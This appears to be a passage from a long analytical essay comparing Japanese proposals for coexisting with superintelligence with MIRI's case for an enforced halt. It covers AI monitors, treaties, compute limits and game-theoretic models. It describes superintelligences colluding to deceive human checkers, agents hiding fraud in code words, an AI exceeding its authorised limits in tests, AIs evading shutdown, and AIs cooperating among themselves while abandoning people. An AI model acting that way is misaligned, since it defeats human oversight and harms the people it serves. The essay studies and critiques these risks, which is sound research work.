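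Yudkowsky and Soares share much of the Japanese texts' moral attitude toward machines, but they don't expect the first superintelligence to return it. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they count themselves among those who would feel betrayed if humans enslaved machines that could think and feel.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

In the Japanese proposals, a society of AIs could develop norms that protect people. In *AGI Ruin*, by contrast, Yudkowsky thinks that if twenty superintelligences with different goals lived alongside humanity, they would naturally cooperate with each other and not with people.

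His example involves two AIs. People ask one, whose goal is to make staples, to design a microscopic factory. They ask the other, whose goal is to make paper clips, to check the design for dangers. The designer could commit itself to sharing the universe equally with any checker that let a dangerous design through. If the checker could verify this commitment by examining the designer's code, deceiving people would serve both AIs' goals, even though people might expect the checker to expose anything that served only staples. People couldn't read the code well enough to join the bargain or notice it.

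The argument seriously challenges the AI immune system, which relies on AIs to report each other. But it assumes that the AIs can verify each other's promises and that none of them cares much about people. If one did, it could expose the bargain, provided people could tell it was the honest one. An AI society with many different goals may therefore be safer than one superintelligence, but only if at least some of those goals favour people.

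AIs may not need such advanced methods to cooperate. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how the agents in that summer's incidents debated, chose leaders and even acted self-sacrificially. Their cooperation doesn't settle whether the norms of an AI society would ever include people.

### Does coexistence require solved alignment?

The LessWrong reader who objected to the manifesto's announcement thought that coexistence with a superintelligence assumes that alignment or control has been solved. This is almost automatically true under the definition Yudkowsky gave in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Any superintelligence that let people live would then count as aligned, however that came about.

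People who use the word more strictly could think that there is an outcome between success and extinction. The reader who defended the manifesto replied that superintelligence might turn out neither entirely aligned nor entirely misaligned, and that people could then look for ways to avoid *s-risks*, futures with suffering on an enormous scale. The defender also read the manifesto as supporting more spending on alignment and control, and noted that Yamakawa himself acknowledges that humanity could offer an all-powerful AI only limited value.

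The strength of this reply depends on how likely the intermediate cases are. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of being fully aligned, a 30% chance of being partly aligned and a 60% chance of being indifferent. If research on coexistence raises the chance of a tolerable life under a partly aligned superintelligence from 20% to 50%, it raises the overall chance by nine percentage points. If the chance of partial alignment is only 1%, as someone with MIRI's views might think, the same research adds 0.3 points. That is still a gain, but someone with those views would do better to work on preventing superintelligence.

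The objection is stronger against the claim that coexistence can *replace* alignment. An AI doesn't become partly aligned by chance, and the most obvious way to make it care a little about people is to train it to before it becomes powerful. Later influence might preserve or strengthen that concern, but it is much harder to see how it could create concern in an AI that had none and needed nothing from people.

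### The race and the premise that nobody can stop it

Yamakawa doubts that anyone can halt development because any organisation or country that slows down risks being overtaken by competitors. He treats a halt as difficult but not impossible, since he allowed for one in the PSS text.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2022. Because computer chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving, he expected that within two years of one actor gaining the ability to destroy the world with AI, five others would have it too. He argued that restraint by the leaders would only delay the danger unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. MIRI has since made such a halt its policy. In a briefing, MIRI (2024) called for a worldwide ban and wrote that oversight by one country and a few allies "will not suffice".

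An example with invented numbers shows why competition might prevent a halt and when it wouldn't. Two countries can each race or stop. Each values a joint halt at 60, winning the race at 100, losing it at 20 and extinction at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone if anyone builds it.

| | The other country races | The other country stops |
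|---|---|---|
| Race | 60(1 − *p*) | 100(1 − *p*) |
| Stop | 20(1 − *p*) | 60 |

If the other country races, racing is always better, because stopping alone doesn't remove the danger. If the other country stops, stopping is better whenever *p* is above 40%. Two governments that accepted MIRI's estimate of the danger would therefore both want to stop, if each could check that the other had. If they put *p* at only 10%, each would do better by racing while the other stopped (90 instead of 60), so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

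Competition is therefore a good reason to expect that countries won't stop on their own. Whether they can stop together depends on what they believe about the danger and whether they can verify compliance. Believing that a halt is impossible could help prevent one, because a government that expects every agreement to fail has no reason to negotiate.

### What an enforceable halt would involve

MIRI has drafted an agreement that would halt dangerous AI advances while letting people keep using existing AI safely (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the details. The United States and China would begin the agreement, and other countries would join later.

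The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, inspectors must approve and monitor the training.
- Above 10<sup>23</sup>, further training of an existing model is forbidden.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, all training is forbidden, apart from specially authorised projects such as medical ones.

These limits are strict. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

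Since software is easy to hide, the agreement mainly restricts hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to move the chips to a monitored site. Each H100 can do up to about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, of which training might use 40%. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lowest threshold and five years to reach the highest. But a hundred hidden clusters of that size, working together efficiently, could reach the highest in 18 days, which helps explain why MIRI also wants to restrict research on training across many sites.

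Better algorithms would weaken the limits on training compute. If training efficiency doubled every year, after ten years 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what takes about 10<sup>27</sup> today. MIRI therefore proposes restricting research into more efficient training and creating a technical body that could lower the thresholds. Policing research would be harder than policing chips because researchers can keep ideas in their heads.

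Countries outside the agreement could still try to build superintelligence. MIRI argues that a halt needn't include everyone, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter and detect most attempts. If sanctions and other measures failed, its members could make limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Enforcement would carry its own risks, especially if the facility belonged to a nuclear power.

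Scher and colleagues (2026) believe the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but accept that the political will doesn't exist. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the American government on AI risk, is more sceptical. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and added that the technology to verify China's compliance isn't ready. He expects the American and Chinese presidents to agree to an emergency halt, but probably only after an AI disaster, such as a month-long power cut that kills two million people. MIRI fears that the first disaster of that size might leave nobody alive to negotiate.

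### The pauses of 2026

The race didn't prevent every pause in 2026. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It then released GPT-6 Astra, and in late September it paused work on its most capable models again. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. These decisions delayed the company's work and probably cost it money.

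Others in the industry also wanted to slow down. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (14 November 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within days the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had backed him. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that late in the year Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable.

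However, a slower race still ends in superintelligence, and a pause by one company may not slow it much. If a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six, it delays superintelligence by at most two months, because the rival then takes the lead. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Under MIRI's agreement, a country that wanted to resume would have to give a year's notice, during which the others could make sure it no longer had the means to build superintelligence.

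The American government didn't turn these pauses into a general halt. At the end of September, leading developers signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to Townhall, requires them to admit outside evaluators to their laboratories. President Trump vowed at the time never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and had said a few days earlier that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". The Townhall column welcomes the accord partly because it avoids a complete stop that might let China catch up, the reasoning Yamakawa expected.

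Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than governments are. The column cites a September poll in which most respondents, including most Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to support a halt, and they might change their minds if it made them poorer. But governments have sometimes restricted profitable technologies after public pressure, so the president's refusal in September doesn't show what he or his successor would do after a disaster.

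The Japanese premise that nobody will stop development holds up as a forecast about the near future. By mid-November 2026, companies had shown that they could pause, but the United States still rejected a halt. The premise would be much harder to defend as a permanent fact about the race. However, Yamakawa's case for preparation depends only on a serious chance that nobody will stop development, and the events of 2026 show that there is one.

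A halt would also help the Japanese programme. Yamakawa and his co-authors want to learn how norms arise among AIs and whether those norms can protect people, and they could study this for decades with AI too weak to threaten anyone. MIRI's draft allows research that doesn't advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide, so much of their work could probably continue under the draft.

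## What the proposals put in place of control

Even if AI development continues and control fails, people could still try to influence how AIs treat them. Researchers who take this approach ask why an AI that runs a power grid would keep a hospital's power on if nobody could shut the AI down, whereas control researchers look for ways to make it obey a shutdown order.

### Three areas of research

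In the PSS proposal, Yamakawa divided the work into three areas.

- *Analysing superintelligence* means learning how its motives and decisions work. He suggested simulating many interacting agents to see which values develop among them, and estimating what people would be worth to a superintelligence.
- *Guiding superintelligence* means making it more likely to treat people well. This includes encouraging altruism, keeping communication open, and managing the period before the superintelligence becomes stable and independent.
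- *Strengthening humanity* means preparing people for a world that AI dominates. They would have to find a purpose in life without traditional work, and decentralise society so that no single AI could rule it. He also suggested settling space, but admitted that this might not help against a superintelligence that actively wanted to harm people.

Of the three areas, only guidance is strictly a way to influence a superintelligence. Analysis helps people choose how to guide it, and strengthening society would help people cope if guidance failed. Much of that strengthening would be worth doing even if humans could keep control, because a country that can run its hospitals without the network is also safer from storms and hackers.

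The proposals give governments new reasons to adopt some familiar policies. Participants in the first Tokyo event recommended stronger cybersecurity and transparent institutions that prevent the concentration of power, according to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. They reasoned that AI has less incentive to attack a society with fewer weak points. Yamakawa proposed a more radical step in his 2024 symposium piece. He suggested recognising superintelligence as a holder of rights, which a government that wanted only control would have little reason to do.

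### How long AIs will need people

People have more influence over AIs that need something from them. In their life revolution paper, Yamakawa and Matsuo expected this need to disappear in stages:

1. AIs need human minds, because computers can't yet reproduce some mental abilities. Both sides gain from cooperating. This stage ends when computers can fully reproduce human intelligence.
2. AIs need human bodies, because people still do some physical work better than robots. This stage ends when better robots appear, or when AIs can control human bodies directly.
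3. AIs need nothing from people. People benefit from the AIs and give nothing back, as barnacles do on a whale.

The grid AI might at first need engineers to diagnose strange faults, then only repair crews to climb the pylons, and finally nobody, because robots could do the climbing. Humans would then gain nothing by offering it repair crews.

The second stage could be long. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, including self-repair, a lasting energy supply and the manufacture of its own hardware. An AI that lacked only one of them might still depend on people.

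Yamakawa pointed out that people could use this dependence to bargain, and might delay AI's independence to keep their advantage. But an AI that wanted to survive could come to see them as opponents. Helping it become independent might avoid that conflict, but people would give up their advantage. They may also lose it without deciding to, since any company that automates a chip factory to save money brings the last stage closer.

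When asked at the first Tokyo event what people could still offer in the last stage, Yamakawa answered that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have built up over long periods. In the PSS proposal he also mentioned human culture, which AIs might consult when they develop their own ethics, and records of human games, which helped train the Go program AlphaGo. But AIs can copy records and then no longer need the people who made them. They may not need the records for long either, since AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100 games to nil.

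### Values first, then norms

People can also influence AIs without offering them anything, by giving them good values while people still build them. An AI that cares about people has a reason to look after them even when it no longer needs them. Early values are therefore the most promising means of influence for the last stage, provided the makers get them right and they persist.

Emergent Machine Ethics (EME) starts with early values but doesn't rely on them alone. Yamakawa and colleagues want humans and AIs to develop "co-creative ethics", norms that favour living together and that grow out of their dealings with each other. EME has three parts:

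- *Human Co-creation Groundwork* gives AIs human values at the start and later prepares people to learn from AIs in turn.
- *Ethics Emergence Dynamics* uses game theory and simulations of learning agents to find the conditions under which cooperative norms arise and survive.
- The *Inter-Intelligence Evaluation System* would let AIs and people judge each other's conduct. It would also turn the theory into criteria that AI monitors can apply.

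The second part uses the idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy* from biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone follows it, the few who do something else fare worse, so their strategies can't spread.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each AI can earn 10 by trading with all the others, and an AI that mistreats people gains an extra 3. AIs that follow a norm against this refuse to trade with any offender they recognise, while offenders will trade with anyone. Let *x* be the share of AIs that follow the norm and *p* the chance that one of them recognises an offender. Then an AI that follows the norm earns

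10 − 10*p*(1 − *x*)

and an offender earns

13 − 10*px*.

If followers recognise half the offenders, an AI does better by following the norm only when more than 80% of AIs already do. At 90%, followers earn 9.5 and offenders 8.5, so the norm spreads. At 70%, the figures are reversed and the norm dies out. If followers recognise 90% of offenders, the threshold falls to about 67%.

All three parts of EME have a role in this example. The groundwork determines how many AIs start with the norm, mutual evaluation makes offenders easier to recognise, and the theory gives the threshold. Timing also matters. Once most AIs are offenders, an AI that treats people well is worse off for doing so, so people can't easily restore the norm by converting a few AIs at a time.

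The norm survives here because AIs punish each other for mistreating people, but they might care only about offences against other AIs. If mistreating people brought a gain of more than 5 and followers recognised only half the offenders, the norm would fail even if every AI started with it.

Someone must also decide what counts as an offence. Saginawa of bitgrit raised this at the second Tokyo event, according to *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. Yamakawa answered that AIs should come to agree about facts as evidence accumulates, but that disagreements about values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. For example, two AIs might agree that a dam would displace 10,000 people and still disagree about whether to build it. Rules for coexistence could provide a way to settle the dispute, but people would still care a great deal about the outcome.

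### Old methods with a new purpose

Yamakawa and colleagues would give AIs their first values using established alignment methods. These include imitation learning, in which an AI copies human examples, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave. The researchers would also extend Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its answers according to written principles. The purpose of these methods would change from setting constraints that people maintain forever to supplying the initial conditions for ethics that develop later.

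A developer who wants permanent control and one who follows EME could train the same model with the same examples and method. Their plans differ more once the model is running. Suppose the grid AI starts cutting power to factories at night because it has come to care about migrating birds. The developer who wants control would retrain it, while the one who follows EME would explain the makers' values, ask for the AI's reasons and perhaps let the change stand, since Yamakawa and colleagues want to treat errors as occasions for dialogue instead of suppressing them.

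Dialogue about birds is reasonable, but dialogue would be dangerous if the AI had stopped caring about the hospital. As long as people can still correct an AI, they have little reason to give up that ability for dialogue, and they can explain a correction as they make it. The strongest argument for restraint is that a later AI may judge humanity by how people treated earlier AIs.

The two approaches also call for different experiments. A developer can test for obedience by giving one model a list of orders, but researchers studying emerging ethics have to let many agents interact for a long time and see which of their initial values survive. This research is useful even to people who expect to keep control, because companies already run large groups of agents.

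Reusing old methods raises a problem for the AI Alignment Network's own argument, which lists Constitutional AI and inverse reinforcement learning as cases of Imposed Failure because humans supply the standard. In the trading example, the outcome depends on the starting point. If early training gave the norm to 70% of AIs instead of 90%, the later dynamics would destroy it. So even if the starting point needn't last, as the network could argue, EME needs the old methods to work well at least once, across most of the AIs that matter.

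### Monitors and a treaty

The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* describes a network of AI monitors. The network could work even if the monitors were imperfect, as long as most of them were honest, had accurate records and controlled more resources than the agents they watched.

At the first Tokyo event, Yamakawa also proposed a *Mutual Benefit Treaty*, an international framework under which humans and AIs would defend themselves jointly and run EME and the immune system worldwide. The event's report describes it in a single line and gives no terms. The chapter's plans include "Smart Treaty Hooks", software that would encode international agreements and automatically flag violations. This would help people discover that an AI had broken the treaty, but they would still need a way to make it comply.

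Without a world police force to enforce it, a treaty lasts only while each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. AIs that needed human repair crews would have a practical reason to keep the treaty, but this reason would disappear in the last stage. Reputation might then give them another reason. If AIs refused to deal with any AI that broke its word, even to people, each would have something to lose by breaking the treaty. As in the trading example, the treaty would then depend on the norms that EME is meant to establish early.

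It's also unclear who would sign for the AIs. Today's models can't bind their successors, and a treaty signed only by governments and companies would be an agreement among humans about AI.

### An intermediary that thinks like a person

Mutual alignment would require humans and superintelligence to understand each other. People might think too slowly to follow a superintelligence, and the superintelligence might understand people poorly. Yamakawa therefore proposed building an AI modelled on the human brain that could think like a person at close to a superintelligence's speed. Its calculations would correspond to activity in the nervous system, so researchers could interpret the AI's states, such as pain and empathy, by comparing them with those of the brain.

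He gave this intermediary five possible roles. It could explain people to other AIs, explain the AIs' thinking and debates to people, and speak up for human welfare in the AI society. It could also preserve human culture and succeed humanity as its descendant, although neither role requires biological humans to survive.

The life revolution paper contains a similar idea, "digital sapiences", which are digital agents that inherit human culture, values and patterns of thought. Yamakawa and Matsuo expected them to keep their place only as long as they contributed to the AI society. This differs from repair work because a digital agent can improve itself and keep up with the others. But it may become less human as it changes to compete.

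Resemblance to a brain may also reveal less than Yamakawa hopes. Neuroscientists can find brain activity associated with pain, but they can't reliably read a person's intentions from a scan. A human-like AI could lie as people do. If it were the only interpreter between people and a superintelligence, both sides might miss the lie.

Yamakawa wanted people to be ready to convert the earliest general AI into a brain-like form, whoever built it, and planned to publish design information as soon as possible. The timing would also be difficult, because the company that built the AI would have to agree to the conversion just when its product was ahead of everyone else's.

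### Threats and trust

Some of the proposed ways to influence a superintelligence could undermine each other. Yamakawa admitted that the threats on his PSS list, such as a worldwide electromagnetic pulse, could destroy a superintelligence's trust, but he didn't explain how to choose between threatening it and keeping its trust.

Yamakawa also listed the threats as a way to make superintelligence more robust, because simulated attacks would show it what to protect. This makes the conflict worse, since a superintelligence that had prepared for an electromagnetic pulse would be safer from accidents and hostile states but harder for people to stop. His suggestion of bluffing about kill switches might also fail, because he published it and a superintelligence could read it.

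Threats and trust can sometimes coexist. The United States and the Soviet Union aimed nuclear missiles at each other and still signed arms agreements, which they checked by inspection. But both knew that each could hurt the other. People could deter an AI in the same way only while they could seriously damage it, so deterrence might also stop working before or during the last stage.

At the second Tokyo event, Hayashi suggested "cognitive warfare against AI" for cases in which people can't easily shut AIs down. People would try to change the beliefs of whole groups of AIs, much as election campaigns do with voters. He reported simulations in which language models with opposing opinions moved towards the middle as they talked. Spreading true information is persuasion and needn't damage trust. But if people spread falsehoods, they risk the same loss of trust as with a bluff, and a superintelligence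 would probably be better at spotting falsehoods than people are at inventing them.

### From human-led to AI-led government

In Yamakawa's planned move from human-led to joint and finally AI-led governance, decentralised groups of people whom the AIs trusted would help to lead the transition. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter has published dates for one part of it, the immune system:

- **2026–2027:** AI detects threats and recommends responses, and people decide.
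- **2027–2032:** AI deals with known threats by itself, and people stay involved in new kinds of cases.
- **2032–2035:** The system runs almost entirely by itself, and watches for catastrophic acts by people as well as by AIs.

AIs would eventually supervise people. This follows from the argument that human rule is itself unsafe, and it would give the AIs great power over anyone they judged dangerous.

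According to the chapter, each phase should establish trust before the next begins, but the roadmap gives dates and no test of trust. If the monitors hadn't earned trust by 2032, keeping to the date would mean abandoning the principle. A government considering joining would also want to know who decides when to start the next phase, and whether it could return to an earlier one. Going back should be easy while people make the decisions, but it might be impossible once the system could treat an attempt to switch it off as a catastrophic act.

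The dates also fit awkwardly with the stages of dependence. If AI would need more than a century to maintain itself without help, it would still depend on people for physical work in 2035, by which time people would have handed over most of the monitoring. That dependence would leave people some means of taking the monitoring back, but they would have given up authority decades before they had to.

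### What exists so far

Most of the programme is still on paper.

| Means of influence | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early values | Established training methods | Using them to start an ethics that AIs then develop |
| Emergent ethics | A theoretical framework | The mathematics of the conditions, large simulations, the evaluation system |
| AI monitors | A detection contest and bitgrit's checks on AI models | The worldwide monitoring network |
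| Mutual Benefit Treaty | A one-line outline | The terms and the parties |
| Human-like intermediary | Research on brain-inspired AI | The intermediary itself |

Yamakawa's *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* lists four public events between July and December 2025, including one in August on the challenges of EME. When it opened, the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026) was inviting researchers and donors to join work on emergent ethics and the immune system.

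Bitgrit's checks are the closest to a working product. Saginawa said that his company uses digital credentials to certify who made an AI model and that nobody has tampered with it, and that human data scientists also audit the models. This would help monitors tell AIs apart, but a model with valid credentials can still misbehave.

The detection contest ran on Bitgrit's website from 1 April to 31 May 2026, with prizes totalling $3,000. Contestants built models that labelled conversations between AI agents as harmful or harmless. *AI Immune System* (2026), the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's announcement, describes the contest as the first empirical test of a core part of the system. The chapter's overview of the programme gives the example of agents assessing insurance claims who agree to inflate them by 20% and split the difference. In later rounds, agents would hide such deals in code words.

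This is a sensible place to start, because monitors that can't detect a fraud in a transcript won't detect a conspiracy. But the contest tested only whether software could recognise harmful conversations, not whether it could stop an agent that was trying to escape. The rules also limited entries to what could run on a single modest graphics processor. Small detectors suit the system's outermost layer, but their success would reveal little about whether monitors could catch an AI far more capable than themselves. People also define what counts as harmful at this stage, so the first working test of the alternative to imposed control still uses standards that humans imposed. The chapter leaves the connection to emergent standards for 2027 onwards.

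## Whether influence can succeed where control fails

Any plan to influence superintelligence has to explain why an AI that overrides the goals people give it would keep the ethics they encourage. Yamakawa himself gave grounds for doubt. In the branching scenarios, he expected that superintelligences with human-centred ethics "will eventually override their ethics in a way that suits their survival".

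### How influence could outlast control

Unlike control, influence can work through an AI's aims instead of against them. An AI that would evade a shutdown order might still keep its promises to other AIs because it wants them to keep theirs. But this seems to leave people with nothing to do, because the AIs will adopt a norm that suits them without human help and drop one that doesn't.

People might still have influence, because more than one norm may suit the AIs. Where everyone drives on the left, no driver has a reason to switch to the right, and vice versa, so whichever rule comes first persists. Similarly, an AI society might be equally stable with or without a norm of protecting people, as in the earlier trading example. People could then decide the outcome by acting early, even if they had no power later.

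Influence can therefore succeed where control fails if a norm that protects people would sustain itself once established, and if people can establish it in time. The first condition is harder to meet than the driving example suggests, because protecting people uses land and energy that an AI could use for something else, whereas driving on the left takes no more resources than driving on the right.

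### Which arguments against control also defeat influence

Greater intelligence makes an AI harder to control because people would have to outwit it. Teaching an AI early on to care about people avoids this problem, since a cleverer AI that cared about them would be better at looking after them. Its makers would have to instil those values before it was clever enough to fake them. Norms, monitors and intermediaries rely on AIs to deal with other AIs, which makes the two sides more evenly matched, but people would struggle to tell whether their own AIs were loyal to them.

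**Goal drift** is the most serious threat to influence. An AI that came to put survival first would lose its early concern for people, and the AIs serving as monitors and intermediaries could drift too. Norms might still restrain AIs whose own goals had changed, just as laws restrain people who care nothing for their potential victims. The forum essay *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* assumes that natural selection will eventually shape superintelligence more than any initial design choice. It also guesses that AI will be able to secure its own resources in one to ten years, whereas Yamakawa expected self-sustaining digital life to take several decades to a few hundred years. If the essay is right on both points, early values have little time to spread before competition starts to erode them.

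If AIs protect the goals they already have, as instrumental convergence predicts, good early values could last. The Japanese proposals require goal drift strong enough to free AIs from the goals people impose but too weak to remove the ethics people encourage. That could be true if those ethics also helped AIs survive, which the positive arguments are meant to show.

AIs' speed hardly affects early values or AI monitors, because neither depends on how quickly people respond. It matters more for norms that emerge among AIs. At ten thousand times human speed, AIs could interact for the equivalent of 27 years in a day, and their norms might settle before people noticed.

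The unpredictability of superintelligences makes it hard to know what kind of influence would help, but people don't need to predict everything. A health official can predict that vaccination will reduce the number of influenza cases without knowing who will catch it. That prediction relies on records of many earlier winters, though, and there are no such records for a society of superintelligences.

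| Does this reason also defeat... | Early values? | Emergent norms? | AI monitors? | Intermediaries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater intelligence | No, if they take hold before the AI can fake them | Partly: AIs may find loopholes | Partly: people can't easily check the monitors | Partly: people can't easily check the translation |
| Goal drift | Yes | Partly: norms hold while breaking them is costly | Yes, if the monitors drift too | Yes, if the intermediary drifts too |
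| Speed | No, though there may be little time to instil them | Partly: norms may settle before people can act | No | Partly: the intermediary keeps up, but people don't |
| Unpredictability | Partly: AIs may apply them in unexpected ways | Mostly: people can't foresee which norms will win | Partly: monitors can react without predicting | Partly: it can explain plans, but may be wrong |

The four means of influence are also less independent than they appear in the table. Monitors and intermediaries need good values, so makers who couldn't give good values to ordinary AIs would probably fail with these as well.

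### Gewirth's principle

Yamakawa hoped that a superintelligence might work out an acceptable ethics for itself. In the branching scenarios, he used an argument from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts for purposes that it wants to achieve.
2. Whatever its purposes, it needs certain goods to achieve them, such as life, freedom and knowledge.
3. It therefore claims a right to those goods.
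4. Its only ground for claiming this right is that it is an agent with purposes, so it must grant the same right to every other such agent.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. If the argument works, a superintelligence would have to respect people's freedom, because people are agents with purposes too. It would have to do so even if people were useless to it, which makes the argument more promising than any appeal to trade.

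The third step is doubtful because needing something is different from having a right to it. A chess player needs her queen, but she doesn't think her opponent is obliged to spare it. Gewirth would answer that an agent who denied having the right would have to accept that others may take what it needs, which contradicts its insistence on keeping it. But the chess player can accept that her opponent may take the queen and still do everything she can to prevent it, without contradiction.

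Even a sound argument would protect people only if the AI cared about being consistent. Many people accept an argument against eating meat and still eat it. A superintelligence would understand Gewirth's reasoning better than anyone, but that understanding wouldn't necessarily change its goals.

Yamakawa paraphrased the principle as "Treat others as you would like to be treated", which creates another difficulty. He noted in the same text that death, equality and privacy would mean something very different to software that can copy itself and move between machines. An AI that didn't mind losing the machine it was running on might see little harm in destroying a human body. Gewirth's own principle works better here because it concerns what other agents need in order to act, and people need their bodies.

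### The Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis

In *Proposing Human Survival Strategy Based on the NAIA Vision*, Yamakawa proposed the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis, a broader hope that some advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. He called it "not proven" and one possible scenario among others.

His claim that human efforts would be futile if convergence were impossible is too strong. People could still survive without convergence by halting development or by building only AI that is too weak to overpower them. If convergence were certain, people would only need to survive until it happened, and wouldn't need to influence AI's final values.

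Yamakawa's two priorities, to bring convergence forward and to avoid extinction until then, take account of this danger. As an illustration, if the transition lasted 30 years and carried a 3% risk of extinction each year, humanity would have about a 40% chance of surviving it. Shortening the transition to 20 years would raise that chance to 54%, while cutting the yearly risk to 2% instead would raise it to 55%. Safeguards that people can build now could therefore help as much as a ten-year advance in machine ethics, and they would help even if convergence never came.

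The hypothesis is hard to test because Yamakawa doesn't specify the conditions. It also concerns only some advanced AI. If one of ten AIs became benevolent and the other nine were indifferent, people's survival would depend on whether the benevolent one could protect them.

In his 2024 paper on universal altruism, Yamakawa considered two ways a superintelligence might come to value all sentient beings: through the demands of surviving in a society, and through its own exploration of values. The second resembles the hope that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths as it would mathematical ones. Bostrom's thesis that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal allows for this, but it means that intelligence alone can't ensure it, because an AI could learn that suffering is bad for those who suffer and still not care.

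Benevolence might not save humanity either. In Yamakawa's flowchart, a superintelligence that is benevolent towards life can lead to three worlds, and humanity dies out in two of them because the AI decides that life brings too much suffering and gently suppresses births. Yamakawa took this idea from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. An AI that followed Gewirth's principle would have to respect the wishes of people who wanted children, so the hope that AI will be benevolent and the hope that it will follow this principle depend on each other.

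### Self-preservation as both threat and hope

The other route to altruism starts from self-interest. The AI Alignment Network argues that, whatever their individual goals, AIs share an interest in their own survival and in a stable society, so they have a reason to keep norms that protect both. It adds that digital agents can copy information using almost no resources, so they gain less by exploiting each other. That second argument doesn't apply to hardware or electricity, which AIs can't copy in the same way.

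A shared interest also doesn't ensure that each AI will do its part. An AI that cheats without getting caught benefits from both the stable society and the cheating. Inoue warns in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* that even an interdependent network of AIs and people could decline through short-term opportunism, exhaustion of shared resources or errors that spread from one AI to the next.

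The same paper treats instrumental convergence as both a threat and a reason for hope. Inoue expects advanced AIs to seek control over humans, who are an uncertain factor in their plans. But if AIs, people and organisations depend on each other in an "ecosystem", Inoue expects AIs to protect it, because its collapse would threaten their goals.

These predictions are compatible because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to protect what it needs and to control or remove what gets in its way. By this reasoning, people are safe while AIs would lose more than they gain by harming them, and in danger once that changes. Inoue's ecosystem assumes from the start that people and AIs depend on each other, which is the condition people would find hardest to maintain.

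If AIs need each other but not people, they have a reason to keep the peace among themselves and take what they want from people. European governments did something similar in 1884 and 1885, when they met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, partly to avoid conflict with each other. No African ruler took part. The agreement helped keep Europe stable but did nothing to protect Africans from conquest.

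Yamakawa did not address this possibility in his 2024 paper on digital life forms. He reasoned that a digital society could support humans because its members would be in harmony with each other. That harmony might help, since a war between AIs could kill everyone, but it gives the AIs no reason to support people.

In *Rebuilding the Tower of Babel*, Inoue investigates whether superintelligences could communicate almost perfectly and whether this could help ethical norms emerge. If people can't take part in that communication, the AIs may develop their norms without human input.

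Yamakawa has also suggested that a sufficiently intelligent AI would preserve diversity because it can't predict which kinds of life or thought it might need one day. He admits that nobody knows how much it would preserve. A few thousand people in a reserve might provide all the diversity it needed, in which case it would have no need for the billions of others.

### Why AIs might cooperate and still drop people

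A standard result from research on cooperation shows how AIs could treat each other well and people badly without any change in their goals. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any study of AI.

Suppose two agents help each other repeatedly. In each round, helping costs an agent *c*, and its partner's help is worth *b* to it. After each round, they meet again with probability *w*. If either stops helping, the other stops too. An agent that keeps helping can expect a total of

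(*b* − *c*) + *w*(*b* − *c*) + *w*<sup>2</sup>(*b* − *c*) + ... = (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*)

while an agent that stops at once gets *b* in this round and nothing afterwards. Continuing is better only if

(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose two AIs help each other, and each act of help gives the recipient *b* = 3 and takes *c* = 1 from the helper. Cooperation is stable whenever *w*, the probability that they meet again, is above *c*/*b*, or 1/3. If an AI instead gives up 1 to help people who can return only 0.5, *w* would have to exceed 2, which is impossible for a probability. Meeting people more often doesn't help, because the AI loses 0.5 each time.

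With *w* = 0.9, an AI's expected payoff is 20 if it keeps helping another AI and 3 if it stops. Its expected payoff is −5 if it keeps helping people and 0.5 if it stops. It would therefore keep helping the other AI and stop helping people.

Other AIs could change this by punishing an AI that drops people. The AI gains 5.5 by dropping people, but would lose 18 if its partner left after the present round. It would therefore keep helping people if it thought its partner was more than about 31% likely to leave in response. But the partner would also lose 18 by leaving, unless it could find a replacement, so it would need some reason to accept that loss, such as concern for people or fear that other AIs would punish it for doing nothing.

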